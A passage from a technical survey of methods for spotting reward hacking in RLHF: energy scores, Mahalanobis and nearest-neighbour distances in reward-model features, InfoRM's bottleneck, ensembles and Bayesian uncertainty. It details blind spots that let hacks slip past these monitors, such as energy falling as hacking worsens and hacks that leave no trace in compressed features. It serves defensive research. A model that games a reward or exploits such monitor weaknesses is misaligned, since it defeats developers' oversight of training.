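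It helps to split the energy of a pair into two parts. Write *m* for the midpoint of the two scores and *d* for the gap between them. Then

$$S = -m - \log\left(2\cosh\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where cosh(*z*) is short for (*e*^*z* + *e*^−*z*)/2. For the scores 2 and 1, *m* is 1.5 and the second term is 0.81, which gives −2.31 again. The second term depends only on the size of the gap, and so does softmax confidence. Whatever energy adds to softmax confidence must therefore come from the midpoint, and the loss places no constraint on the midpoint.

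Image classifiers have the same freedom in their logits, and Grathwohl and colleagues train it separately to model how probable each image is. Liu and colleagues compute the energy from classifiers without this separate training. They argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar images anyway, because it raises the logit of the correct label. That argument is weaker for reward models. The gradient for a pair pushes the chosen response's score up exactly as much as it pushes the rejected response's score down, so the midpoint moves only as a side effect of the weights the two responses share. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) likewise concludes that, for models that pick from a list of options, thresholding the energy works only as far as training happens to produce helpful regularities.

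### What softmax confidence measures

The shift doesn't change softmax confidence, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. But the gap measures how closely the reward model rates two responses, not whether they resemble its training data. Two excellent, nearly identical answers to a routine question might score 4.1 and 4.0, which gives a confidence of 0.52, so the detector flags a familiar pair. If two answers in a format that no annotator saw score 6 and 1, the confidence is 0.99 and the detector doesn't flag them.

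In Marín's version with longer lists, four options each get a probability of 25% whether they are equally inadequate or equally good. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore classes the gap as a measure of uncertainty about the preference, not about the reward itself.

### Energy falls as reward rises

Reinforcement learning often needs a verdict on one response at a time. With a single response there is no gap, so softmax confidence is always 1, and the energy score becomes

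$$S = -\log e^{r} = -r$$

So the anomaly score, or energy, is the reward with its sign reversed, and the detector flags low-reward answers, which training already pushes the policy to avoid. Each point of reward the policy gains lowers its energy by a point, whether it gained the point by doing the task better or by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. In the worst of the frozen Atari runs, an energy score computed from the learned reward would have fallen as the reward hacking got worse, making the play look increasingly familiar.

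Pairs have the same problem, because raising either score lowers the energy of the pair. A developer could also flag suspiciously high scores, but then what counts as high for each prompt depends on the free constant. LeVine and colleagues tested translated and scrambled text, which nobody had optimised to score well, so their AUROC figures don't cover this case.

### Why the energy score carries any signal

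Energy still did better than both chance and softmax confidence in their test, so the midpoint must have contained some information. This is probably because a reward model trained on comparisons learns to score garbled or irrelevant answers below good ones, and still gives them low scores when both answers in a pair have the same fault.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide some support for this in six more recent reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they attached responses to the wrong prompts, scores fell in all six models, by an average of between 1.1 and 3.7 standard deviations, although the loss doesn't require absolute scores to fall.

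On this account, energy detects the unfamiliar behaviour that resembles bad work. It would miss the page of proof-checking code from the earlier mathematics example, because the answer with the highest score also has the lowest energy.

Much of the remaining variation in the midpoint is unhelpful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of variation in scores that lay between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings, this share was 34% to 64% for the six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. Responses to longer prompts also scored up to 0.39 standard deviations lower than responses to shorter ones, although people found them about equally helpful. A detector based on energy would therefore tend to flag long prompts for no good reason.

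Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a raw-score cut-off that kept the top 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series. It kept 26% to 35% of the other half, which is acceptably close. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-off kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. A developer who set an alarm for a given false positive rate on the first dataset could expect quite a different rate on the second.

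### Removing the ambiguity

A preference model avoids the free constant because it takes both responses together and outputs the strength of the preference directly. Xu and colleagues point out that enough comparisons determine this output uniquely within the range of the data. This makes it a well-defined quantity to be uncertain about. However, the output only measures how lopsided a comparison is, and it can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar pairs. Xu and colleagues add a separate estimate of distance from the training data, and use it to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge.

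Developers who want to keep a score for each response can centre it instead, by subtracting the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt. If the references average 1.2, a response that scores 2 has a centred score of 0.8. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change this, because 7 − 6.2 is also 0.8. But centring also removes any other effect that the response and the references share. If an odd prompt lowers every score, for example, the centred scores won't show it. Centring can therefore help developers find an odd response to a prompt, but not an odd prompt.

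Centring also discards information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the six reward models to pick the best 30% of HelpSteer responses across all prompts. With raw scores, the chosen responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random choice. Centring lowered this average for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts in this dataset had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected that. The experiment tested only the selection of good data, and the effect of centring on anomaly detection has not yet been measured.

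Another option is to constrain the level of the scores during training. *RewardUQ* describes a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their midpoint towards zero. The penalty is mainly meant to make the members of an ensemble comparable. On a model trained this way, a midpoint far from zero might also be a sign of unfamiliar input, but this is untested speculation.

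Absolute ratings constrain the level of the scores more meaningfully. If the model has to predict that an answer deserves a 3, adding 5 to its score makes the error larger. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without the loss term that fits each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with this term chose responses rated 0.12 points higher, even though it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). Developers who look only at accuracy on held-out comparisons would pick the model that chose lower-rated responses. But ratings are scarcer than comparisons, and people give them less consistently.

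Marín's remedy adds an answer meaning "none of these" and fixes its energy at zero for every input. Adding the same constant to all the energies would move this one off zero, so the constant is no longer arbitrary. The correct option is missing from 30% of the training lists, and from these the model learns to bring the energy of every remaining option close to zero. The system chooses categories for requests and support tickets and is not a reward model, but the problem has the same form. In Marín's ablations, most of the benefit came from the training examples with no correct option, and the fixed zero added a small improvement. The finished model still picked an option in 31.8% of the test cases where none was right.

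Liu and colleagues' image results support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned their classifier to give low energy to familiar images and high energy to a large collection of outliers from the web, and the share of unfamiliar images it accepted fell from 33% to 3.3%. An older method that also trains on outliers but uses softmax confidence accepted 8.5%. So having examples of what to reject mattered more than the choice between energy and softmax.

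*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) applies this approach to a reward model. It adds a second output, trained on synthetic examples, that labels each input as familiar or unfamiliar. A developer can then discard scores for kinds of text on which the reward model does badly, and a single number no longer has to represent both quality and familiarity. The weakness is the choice of examples, as it was for the image detector trained on cups and skyscrapers, because a policy in training may well find an exploit unlike anything in the synthetic set.

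## Measuring distance in the model's internal features

A reward model computes a score in two stages. A large network first turns the prompt and the answer into a vector of numbers, often several thousand, called hidden activations or features. A small final layer then turns this vector into the score. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum, *r* = *w* · *h*, where *h* is the feature vector and *w* holds the learned weights.

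Very different feature vectors can give the same weighted sum. If the weights are (1, 1, 0), answers with features (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 50) both score 3. If the third feature never exceeded 2 in the training data, the second answer is very unusual, but its score looks ordinary. A detector that works on *h* directly can detect this. Unlike the energy score, it needs access to the model's internals and a reference set.

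### Mahalanobis distance

The best-known detector of this kind uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean of a set, in units of how much the set varies in each direction. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed it for the features of image classifiers. For a reward model, the procedure is:

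1. Run every reference answer through the reward model and record its feature vector, usually from the last layer before the score.
2. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together.
3. For a new answer with features *h*, compute

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

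4. Flag the answer if *D* is above a threshold.

Suppose a model has only two features, which are uncorrelated and average 0 over the reference set. The first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. New answers at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4, because the first answer is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four.

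If the reference features follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. This gives each distance a p-value, the probability that an ordinary answer lies at least that far out. With two features, the p-value is $e^{-D^2/2}$, which is 0.61 for the first answer and 0.0003 for the second.

The covariance also helps detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose an answer's length and its number of paragraphs each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An answer one standard deviation above average on both features is at a distance of 1.03 from the mean. An equally long answer with a paragraph count one standard deviation below average is at a distance of 4.5.

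Real reward models have far more features, which makes distances less intuitive. With 128 features, an ordinary answer has a squared distance of about 128, because each feature contributes 1 on average, and only 1% of ordinary answers exceed 168. These figures assume that the developer knows the true mean and covariance. If she estimates them from 500 reference answers, new answers from the same source average about 173, even when the features are Gaussian, and more than half of them exceed the 168 threshold. The 500 answers themselves still average 128, so testing the detector on them wouldn't reveal the problem. With 10,000 reference answers, the average for new ones falls to about 130.

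*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) found a similar weakness in a Mahalanobis detector for robots, which recognised every unfamiliar case in the test but was prone to overfitting its calibration examples. One remedy is to ignore correlations and estimate only a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, although this simpler detector would miss the long answer with few paragraphs. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach on changes in activations between consecutive layers, where a model such as Llama-3-8B has 4,096 features.

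Dividing by the variance helps most when the differences worth catching lie in directions where the reference set hardly varies. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, the most telling anomalies were in such directions, but this can't be relied on in general. Li and colleagues searched for the feature directions that best exposed particular sets of unfamiliar images. Using only those directions improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set could make detection worse on another.

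A low-variance direction in a reward model's features may well encode something harmless. If every reference answer is in English, a French answer can lie far from the reference data even when the reward model scores it correctly. In Feng and colleagues' tests on safety classifiers, a Mahalanobis detector helped most on data whose features lay furthest from the axis between safe and unsafe text.

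### Nearest neighbours

A single mean and covariance describe the reference set as one oval cloud. Suppose a feature is near −3 for the half of the reference answers that are prose and near 3 for the half that are code. The mean is 0, so a new answer at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although it resembles none of the reference answers.

The original method for classifiers partly avoids this by fitting a separate mean for each label and measuring the distance to the closest one. Comparison data have no such labels, and even a single label's features may not form the oval shape of a Gaussian distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on an image classifier's features and found that they were not Gaussian for any label. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a correction called Mahalanobis++, which rescales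 every feature vector to length 1 so that the features fit a Gaussian better.

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption. Their detector also rescales the vectors to length 1 and stores those of the whole reference set. The anomaly score is the ordinary distance from a new vector to its *k*-th nearest stored vector. In the example with prose and code, the answer at 0 would be about 3 units from its nearest neighbours. This leaves out the rescaling, which makes no sense for a single feature. Choosing a *k* above 1 prevents one unusual reference example from making everything near it look familiar. They used *k* = 50 for a reference set of 50,000 small images.

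With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 29% of unfamiliar ones and the Mahalanobis detector accepted 38%, averaged over five test sets. The Mahalanobis detector was better on three of the five sets, but its average was worse mainly because it did much worse on the other two. It accepted only 9% of house-number pictures, against 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of photos of places, against 48%.

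The nearest-neighbour detector also doesn't need to invert a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable. It has to keep every reference vector, though Sun and colleagues note that modern approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions. They also found that the detector performed poorly on a standard classifier's features without the rescaling. However, rescaling removes the vector's length, so the detector can't recognise an answer whose vector is unusual only in length.

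### Feature collapse

No distance measure can separate two inputs that have the same features. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) study this problem, called feature collapse, in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. In their simplest demonstration, a network learns to separate two blobs of points on a plane. It needs only one direction to separate them, so it maps the plane onto a line, and a point far from both blobs lands in the middle of one of them. The earlier example from Li and colleagues, in which dogs had almost the same features as cats, is another case.

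They also tested models that combine a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. One such model classified small photos of animals and vehicles with 93.6% accuracy, but its AUROC for telling these photos from pictures of house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance. With a constraint against collapse, the AUROC rose to 0.959. A second model's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained versions also used a different network, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. The training objective of these models also encourages collapse, which an ordinary network's objective does not necessarily do.

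The constraint, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) also describes, ties distances between features to distances between inputs:

$$K_L \, d_I(x, x') \le d_F(f(x), f(x')) \le K_U \, d_I(x, x')$$

Here *f* is the network up to its features, $d_I$ and $d_F$ are distances between inputs and between features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

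We still have to choose how to measure distance between inputs, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that this is hard for high-dimensional data. Text is particularly difficult. If we measured distance by counting changed words, a network that preserved it would place "the proof is valid" very close to "the proof is not valid", and might place two faithful paraphrases far apart because they share almost no words.

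Keeping more information can also do harm. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) warns that features which don't help with the task may introduce spurious correlations. In one experiment, an architecture that forced a digit classifier to encode colour gave worse results on coloured digits.

Reward models usually start out as language models, whose features already distinguish many inputs, so their features may collapse less than those of a classifier trained from scratch. But comparison training does nothing to preserve distinctions that never affected the annotators' choices. Wang and colleagues describe reward models as lossy compression, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument can end up with the same score. If the two also end up with the same features, a distance-based detector will not flag the fabricated argument.

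### InfoRM

Despite that problem, the most thorough work on feature distance in reward models discards information on purpose. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that a reward model should keep only what predicts human preference, and that reward hacking shows up as outliers in the features that remain. They call their model InfoRM. The paper extends an earlier conference paper, *InfoRM* (2024), which first applied this kind of compression to reward models and used it to detect overoptimisation.

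Their objective is an information bottleneck:

$$\max \; I(S; Y) - \beta \, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

*X* is the pair of answers, *Y* is the annotator's choice between them, and *S* is a short vector of compressed features, called the latent representation. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours features that predict the choice, and the second penalises any other information the features contain about the answers. β, which is different from the earlier βs, sets the strength of that penalty.

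Neither term can be computed exactly, so InfoRM trains on an approximation. For each answer, the network produces a mean *m* and a standard deviation σ for each of 128 or 256 latent features, then draws a value for each feature from the corresponding bell curve. A small second network computes the score from these values. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty plus β times a KL divergence, which for a single feature is

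$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right)$$

A feature with *m* = 0 and σ = 1 for every answer has no penalty, but it is pure noise. A feature that records something precisely, with *m* = 2 and σ = 0.1, has a penalty of 3.8, or 0.38 after multiplying by β = 0.1, the value that worked best. Such a feature will remain after training only if it improves the predictions of human choices by more than its penalty.

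The reference set consists of answers from the supervised fine-tuned model, a language model that has learned from example conversations but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. This is the policy's starting point. To monitor a training run, Miao and colleagues then do the following:

1. Extract latent features for the reference answers and for the policy's current answers.
2. Fit a mean and covariance to the reference features and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each current answer.
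3. Convert each distance to a p-value using the chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom per latent feature.
4. Report the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01. This is the Mahalanobis outlier proportion.

With 128 latent features, the cut-off is the squared distance of 168 given earlier. If reinforcement learning had changed nothing, about 1% of answers should exceed it. If 150 out of 1,000 exceed it, the outlier proportion is 15%.

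When policies trained against a standard reward model, this proportion stayed low at first and rose sharply later in training. In the later stages, GPT-4 also chose their answers over the starting model's less often, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The proportion stayed low for policies trained with InfoRM.

The same distance can also serve as a penalty during training. The policy then maximises

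$$r(x) - \gamma \, D(x)$$

where γ is again best at about 0.1. An answer with a reward of 3.0 and a distance of 11 nets 1.9, while one with a higher reward of 3.8 and a distance of 25 nets only 1.3. The KL penalty described earlier charges the policy for changing the probability of any word. This one charges only for changes that appear in the latent features, so in principle the policy can alter its style freely as long as the style doesn't matter to annotators.

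### What the penalty achieved

Miao and colleagues tested four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's published comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the policies on an equal mix of prompts from the two sets. GPT-4 then compared answers from differently trained policies, judging each pair twice, once in each order.

The best-controlled test of the distance penalty uses InfoRM as the reward model throughout and changes only the penalty. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the policy with the distance penalty won and lost. The rest were ties.

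| Language model | Against no penalty, helpfulness prompts | Against no penalty, harmlessness prompts | Against KL penalty, helpfulness prompts | Against KL penalty, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28 / 24 | 39 / 16 | 57 / 13 | 30 / 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 / 19 | 42 / 20 | 51 / 16 | 33 / 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 / 28 | 35 / 20 | 51 / 17 | 32 / 28 |
| Llama3-8B | 26 / 21 | 44 / 18 | 62 / 17 | 32 / 26 |

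On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM already showed no obvious hacking, the distance penalty added little but did no harm. The KL penalty did much worse, probably because it also held back useful changes. On harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained under InfoRM, the distance penalty clearly helped, though it only slightly outperformed the KL penalty.

On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM with its bottleneck but no penalty lost more often than it won against a standard reward model with a KL penalty for two of the four models (30% wins to 38% losses for Qwen2.5-7B, and 25% to 27% for Llama3-8B). With the distance penalty, it won more often than it lost for all four.

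### Whether the outliers are reward hacking

To check what the outliers were, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label the policies' answers as hacked or not, across fifteen datasets and all four language models. The hacked answers consistently had much larger distances. The other answers from the same trained policies stayed close to the reference set. That is the most encouraging part of the result, because a detector that responded only to training having changed the policy would have flagged those answers too. The evidence is plots of the distances, without recall or false positive rates, so it is hard to say how many good answers a given threshold would flag.

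Miao and colleagues did not find this pattern in the features of a standard reward model, where answers were more scattered and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. The choice of distance also mattered. Even in InfoRM's latent space, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily in ordinary Euclidean distance, and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, was near zero for all answers. So a developer can't expect the same results from attaching a Mahalanobis detector to an existing reward model.

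She could train InfoRM purely as a monitor, though. Miao and colleagues used the outlier proportion to decide when to stop training a policy against a standard reward model, and this worked better than using a KL penalty with that model. An advantage they don't dwell on is that training puts no direct pressure on the policy to stay inside the familiar region while hacking the standard reward model, because neither InfoRM's score nor its distances are part of the policy's reward.

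The distance penalty removes this advantage. Miao and colleagues cite the low proportion of outliers under the penalty as confirmation that it reduces hacking. But outliers are identified using the same distance that the penalty reduces, so their proportion would fall whether or not hacking did. Win rates judged by GPT-4 are better evidence, since the policy was not trained on them.

GPT-4's labels are also limited by the prompt, which defined hacking as severe repetition, refusing harmless requests out of excessive caution, or straying far from the question. These all change an answer conspicuously, so a distance detector should do well on them. Invented citations meet none of the criteria, so an answer containing them would count as normal. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that such labels agree with human judgement.

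The p-values, including the 1% threshold, also shouldn't be taken literally. To make the reference features roughly Gaussian, Miao and colleagues discard reference answers that lie too far from the centre, which makes the reference set look less spread out than it is. In one dimension, dropping everything beyond two standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution would raise the false alarm rate of a 1% test to about 2.3%, and the effect could be larger for data with more extreme values. They also apply an extra mapping to the latent features that makes hacked answers stand out more. A rise in the outlier proportion during training is still informative.

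A more basic worry is that the bottleneck is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict annotators' preferences, which is a form of feature collapse. Repetition and refusals probably stand out because length and caution influence annotators, so the latent features record them and the policy pushes them to extremes. A hack that depends on something annotators never reacted to would leave no trace in those features.

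A reward model could instead keep this information apart from the score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that splits its features into two groups. The model computes the score from one group and is trained to put whatever doesn't predict preference, such as length or flattery, in the other. A third component reconstructs the original features from both groups, which discourages the model from losing information. The paper uses this method to make the score more robust, not to detect anomalies, but a detector that used both groups might pick up changes that the score properly ignores. This is speculation, and such a detector would bring back the false alarms from harmless changes of style.

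### The choice of reference answers

InfoRM measures distance from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning, not from the answers the reward model was trained to score. These two sets can differ a lot. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the starting models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, while the reward models were trained on Anthropic's comparisons. If a starting model already wrote in a style that the comparisons never covered, the detector would treat that style as familiar, even though the reward model might score it unreliably. The detector could also flag the kind of answers that annotators had often compared and liked, if the policy learned to write them but the starting model rarely had.

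Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism, which lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain. The proof assumes that the answers in the comparison data came from the starting model, but in their experiments they did not. It also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas InfoRM computes it with a small neural network. The win rates suggest that the penalty works well, but the proof doesn't explain why it worked in these experiments.

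An alternative is to measure distance from the reward model's own training data. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pessimism's Paradox*, with discouraging results. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, each held to its starting point with a different strength, then optimised all three against a group of small reward models on maths problems with known answers. The most tightly held policy gave the answers closest to the reward models' training data, but it also had the most reward hacking, measured by how far the reward models' score exceeded the policy's real accuracy over the whole run (146, against 43 and 31 for the other two).

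This is weak evidence. Three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The paper also reports that the gap between score and accuracy was mostly negative, which by its own definition means the score lagged behind accuracy. And it used cosine distance, the measure that failed to separate anything in InfoRM's latent space. Still, the result fits the earlier point that a policy can exploit errors on familiar-looking answers. The reward models also disagreed with one another slightly more on the answers of the policy closest to their training data than on those of the other two policies.

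## Using disagreement between models and Bayesian uncertainty

The small reward models in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment form an ensemble, which means several models trained for the same task. Disagreement among them can serve as an anomaly score. The developer scores an answer with every model and flags it if the scores differ widely. The developer does not need to store a reference set, because the comparisons used to train the models already determine where they agree.

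The method relies on the training data being consistent with more than one scoring rule. Suppose three reward models score maths answers using only the number of steps and the number of checks. In the training comparisons, every answer had as many checks as steps. One model learned to give 2 points per step, another 2 points per check, and the third 1 point for each step and each check. All three fit the data equally well and give 2 points to an answer with one step and one check. But they give 6, 0 and 3 points to an answer with three steps and no checks.

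In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in real reward models. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one into five reward models, again with different seeds. At 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 new summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not.

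### Turning disagreement into a number

The usual anomaly score is the standard deviation of the members' scores. For *K* members with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and mean $\bar r$,

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

The scores 6, 0 and 3 have a mean of 3 and a spread of 3, while three scores of 2 have a spread of 0. The members' scores are comparable only if training also fixes the free constant described earlier. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest gap between any two of its three members' scores instead of the spread, which would give 6 for the first set.

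The spread is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty and leave out noise in the labels. This is easiest to see with preference probabilities. If member *k* predicts a probability $p_k$ that the first answer is better, and the average prediction is $\bar p$, the total variance of the label splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_k) + \mathrm{mean}\left[p_k(1-p_k)\right]$$

In the earlier example with two jokes, both members predict 0.5. The total is 0.25, all of it in the second term, which measures noise. For the unfamiliar pair, the members predict 0.95 and 0.05. The total is again 0.25, but 0.2025 of it is disagreement between the members and 0.0475 is noise.

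Lou and colleagues measure the noise separately by having each reward model predict a mean and a standard deviation for human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness. The predicted standard deviation reflects how much ratings vary, and the gap between the models' predictions reflects what the models haven't learned. Lou and colleagues suggest discarding or penalising rewards when either measure is high.

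In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) trained classifiers to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then tested them on text from two other tasks. Epistemic uncertainty distinguished familiar from unfamiliar text, but with the paper's own method, aleatoric uncertainty did so better. This suggests that aleatoric uncertainty is worth keeping when looking for unfamiliar inputs, although the classifiers were not reward models.

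### What an ensemble costs

A full ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to train and to run as one. Most versions that need less computation share a single pretrained network, called the backbone, and vary only a small part of it.

| Method | What differs between members | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | All the weights | Training, storing and running every member |
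| Small heads | The last few layers, which turn features into a score | One pass through the backbone for all members |
| Low-rank adapters | A small correction to the backbone's weights | Little storage, but a separate pass for each member |
| Dropout | Which features are randomly set to zero | One trained model, with repeated calculations after the point where features are dropped |

Small heads take the least compute and memory to add. On a backbone with 4,096 features, a head with two layers of 128 units has about 540,000 weights, so 20 heads have about 11 million, compared with several billion in the backbone. But all the heads receive the same features, so feature collapse in the backbone affects every head.

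Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can change the features themselves. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes LoRA ensembles as keeping much of a full ensemble's accuracy and calibration with a fraction of the computation.

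Dropout was originally a training technique that sets randomly chosen features to zero so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. A developer can leave it on after training, score the same answer 20 times with different features set to zero, and use the spread of the scores as an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

It is unclear how much effectiveness ensembles lose when they are designed to use less compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear heads on a shared backbone protected a policy about as well as three separate 1.3-billion-parameter reward models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles worked better against reward hacking than linear heads.

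Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, consider ensembles too computationally demanding to run during reinforcement learning, so they train one reward model to predict a range of likely rewards for each answer and use the width of the range as the uncertainty. They set the widths using held-out examples, so that the ranges contain the true reward as often as intended. However, this guarantee depends on new answers coming from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and training soon changes the distribution of the policy's answers.

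### The Bayesian linear head

Another way to avoid training several models is to calculate how uncertain a single head's weights are. Suppose the score is again a weighted sum of the answer's features *z*, so that *r* = θ · *z*. A Bayesian treatment starts with a bell curve over possible weights θ and narrows it as comparisons arrive. The remaining uncertainty about the score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i (z_i^{+} - z_i^{-})(z_i^{+} - z_i^{-})^{\top}$$

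Here $z_i^{+}$ and $z_i^{-}$ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers in comparison *i*, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ sets how narrow the initial bell curve is. *H* measures how often and how strongly the answers in a training pair differed in each direction.

Suppose there are two features and λ is 1. In 100 comparisons, the two answers differed by 1 in the first feature and were equal in the second. Then *H* has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For an answer with features (1, 0), the uncertainty is √(1/101), or about 0.10. For (0, 1) it is 1.0, because no comparison provided any evidence about the second weight.

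The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but *H* is built from differences within pairs rather than differences from a mean. If every training answer is in French, a feature that encodes French never differs within a pair, so its weight remains uncertain no matter how many French answers annotators compare. This uncertainty is reasonable given the free constant, but it can make the scores of familiar answers look uncertain.

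The problem goes away if the developer only compares answers to the same prompt. For example, an answer with features (1, 1) and another with features (0, 1) each have an uncertainty of about 1.0. The shared feature cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference is (1, 0), which has an uncertainty of only 0.10.

This calculation also simplifies the full Bayesian one, which weights each comparison by at most 0.25, and by less when the model already predicts the winner confidently. If all 100 comparisons had the maximum weight, the first uncertainty would be 0.20 instead of 0.10. Leaving out the weights lets a developer update *H* with little computation as labels arrive, but the results then need rescaling. Xu and colleagues' distance estimate uses a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, which is closely related to this head.

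### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ* compared four of these methods under the same conditions: 20 small heads, eight LoRA adapters, 20 dropout masks and a Bayesian linear head. The dropout version had no separate scoring layer. It derived the reward from how much preference training had raised the probability of an answer.

The training data came from three collections of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparison pairs. The test was RewardBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Some reward models started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

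Each method assigns each answer a score *r* and an uncertainty *u*, which define an interval from *r* − β*u* to *r* + β*u*. Here β is a chosen scaling factor, unrelated to the earlier ones. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Suppose two answers score 3 and 1, and β is 2. If both uncertainties are 0.4, the intervals run from 2.2 to 3.8 and from 0.2 to 1.8, so the prediction is confident. If both are 0.6, the intervals overlap and it isn't.

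The most useful measure here is the share of all pairs on which the model is both confident and wrong. A model can keep this share low by never being confident, so the paper combines it with the share on which the model is confident and right. With *A* for accuracy, *T* for the confident and right share, and *F* for the confident and wrong share, the ranking score is

$$\frac{T}{A + 0.2(1-A)} - \frac{F}{(1-A) + 0.2A}$$

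A model with 80% accuracy that is confidently right on 40% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.48 − 0.14 = 0.34.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the small heads when both were trained on the smallest dataset. The starting model had a larger effect. The Bayesian head and the small heads, which can't change the backbone's features, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general-purpose Qwen3 model, where they did worse than LoRA and dropout. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so they may have underestimated both kinds of head.

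Scores improved less and less as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in the larger models. As size increased, the share of confident correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident errors fell.

*RewardUQ* left out policy training to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation. The answers in RewardBench were new to these reward models, but they did not come from a policy trained to score well with them. A method could therefore rank first on RewardBench and still fail to flag the answers a policy learns to produce after thousands of updates.

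### Whether spread tracks error

The first test on language reward models was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles from copies of one pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on a different random half of about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

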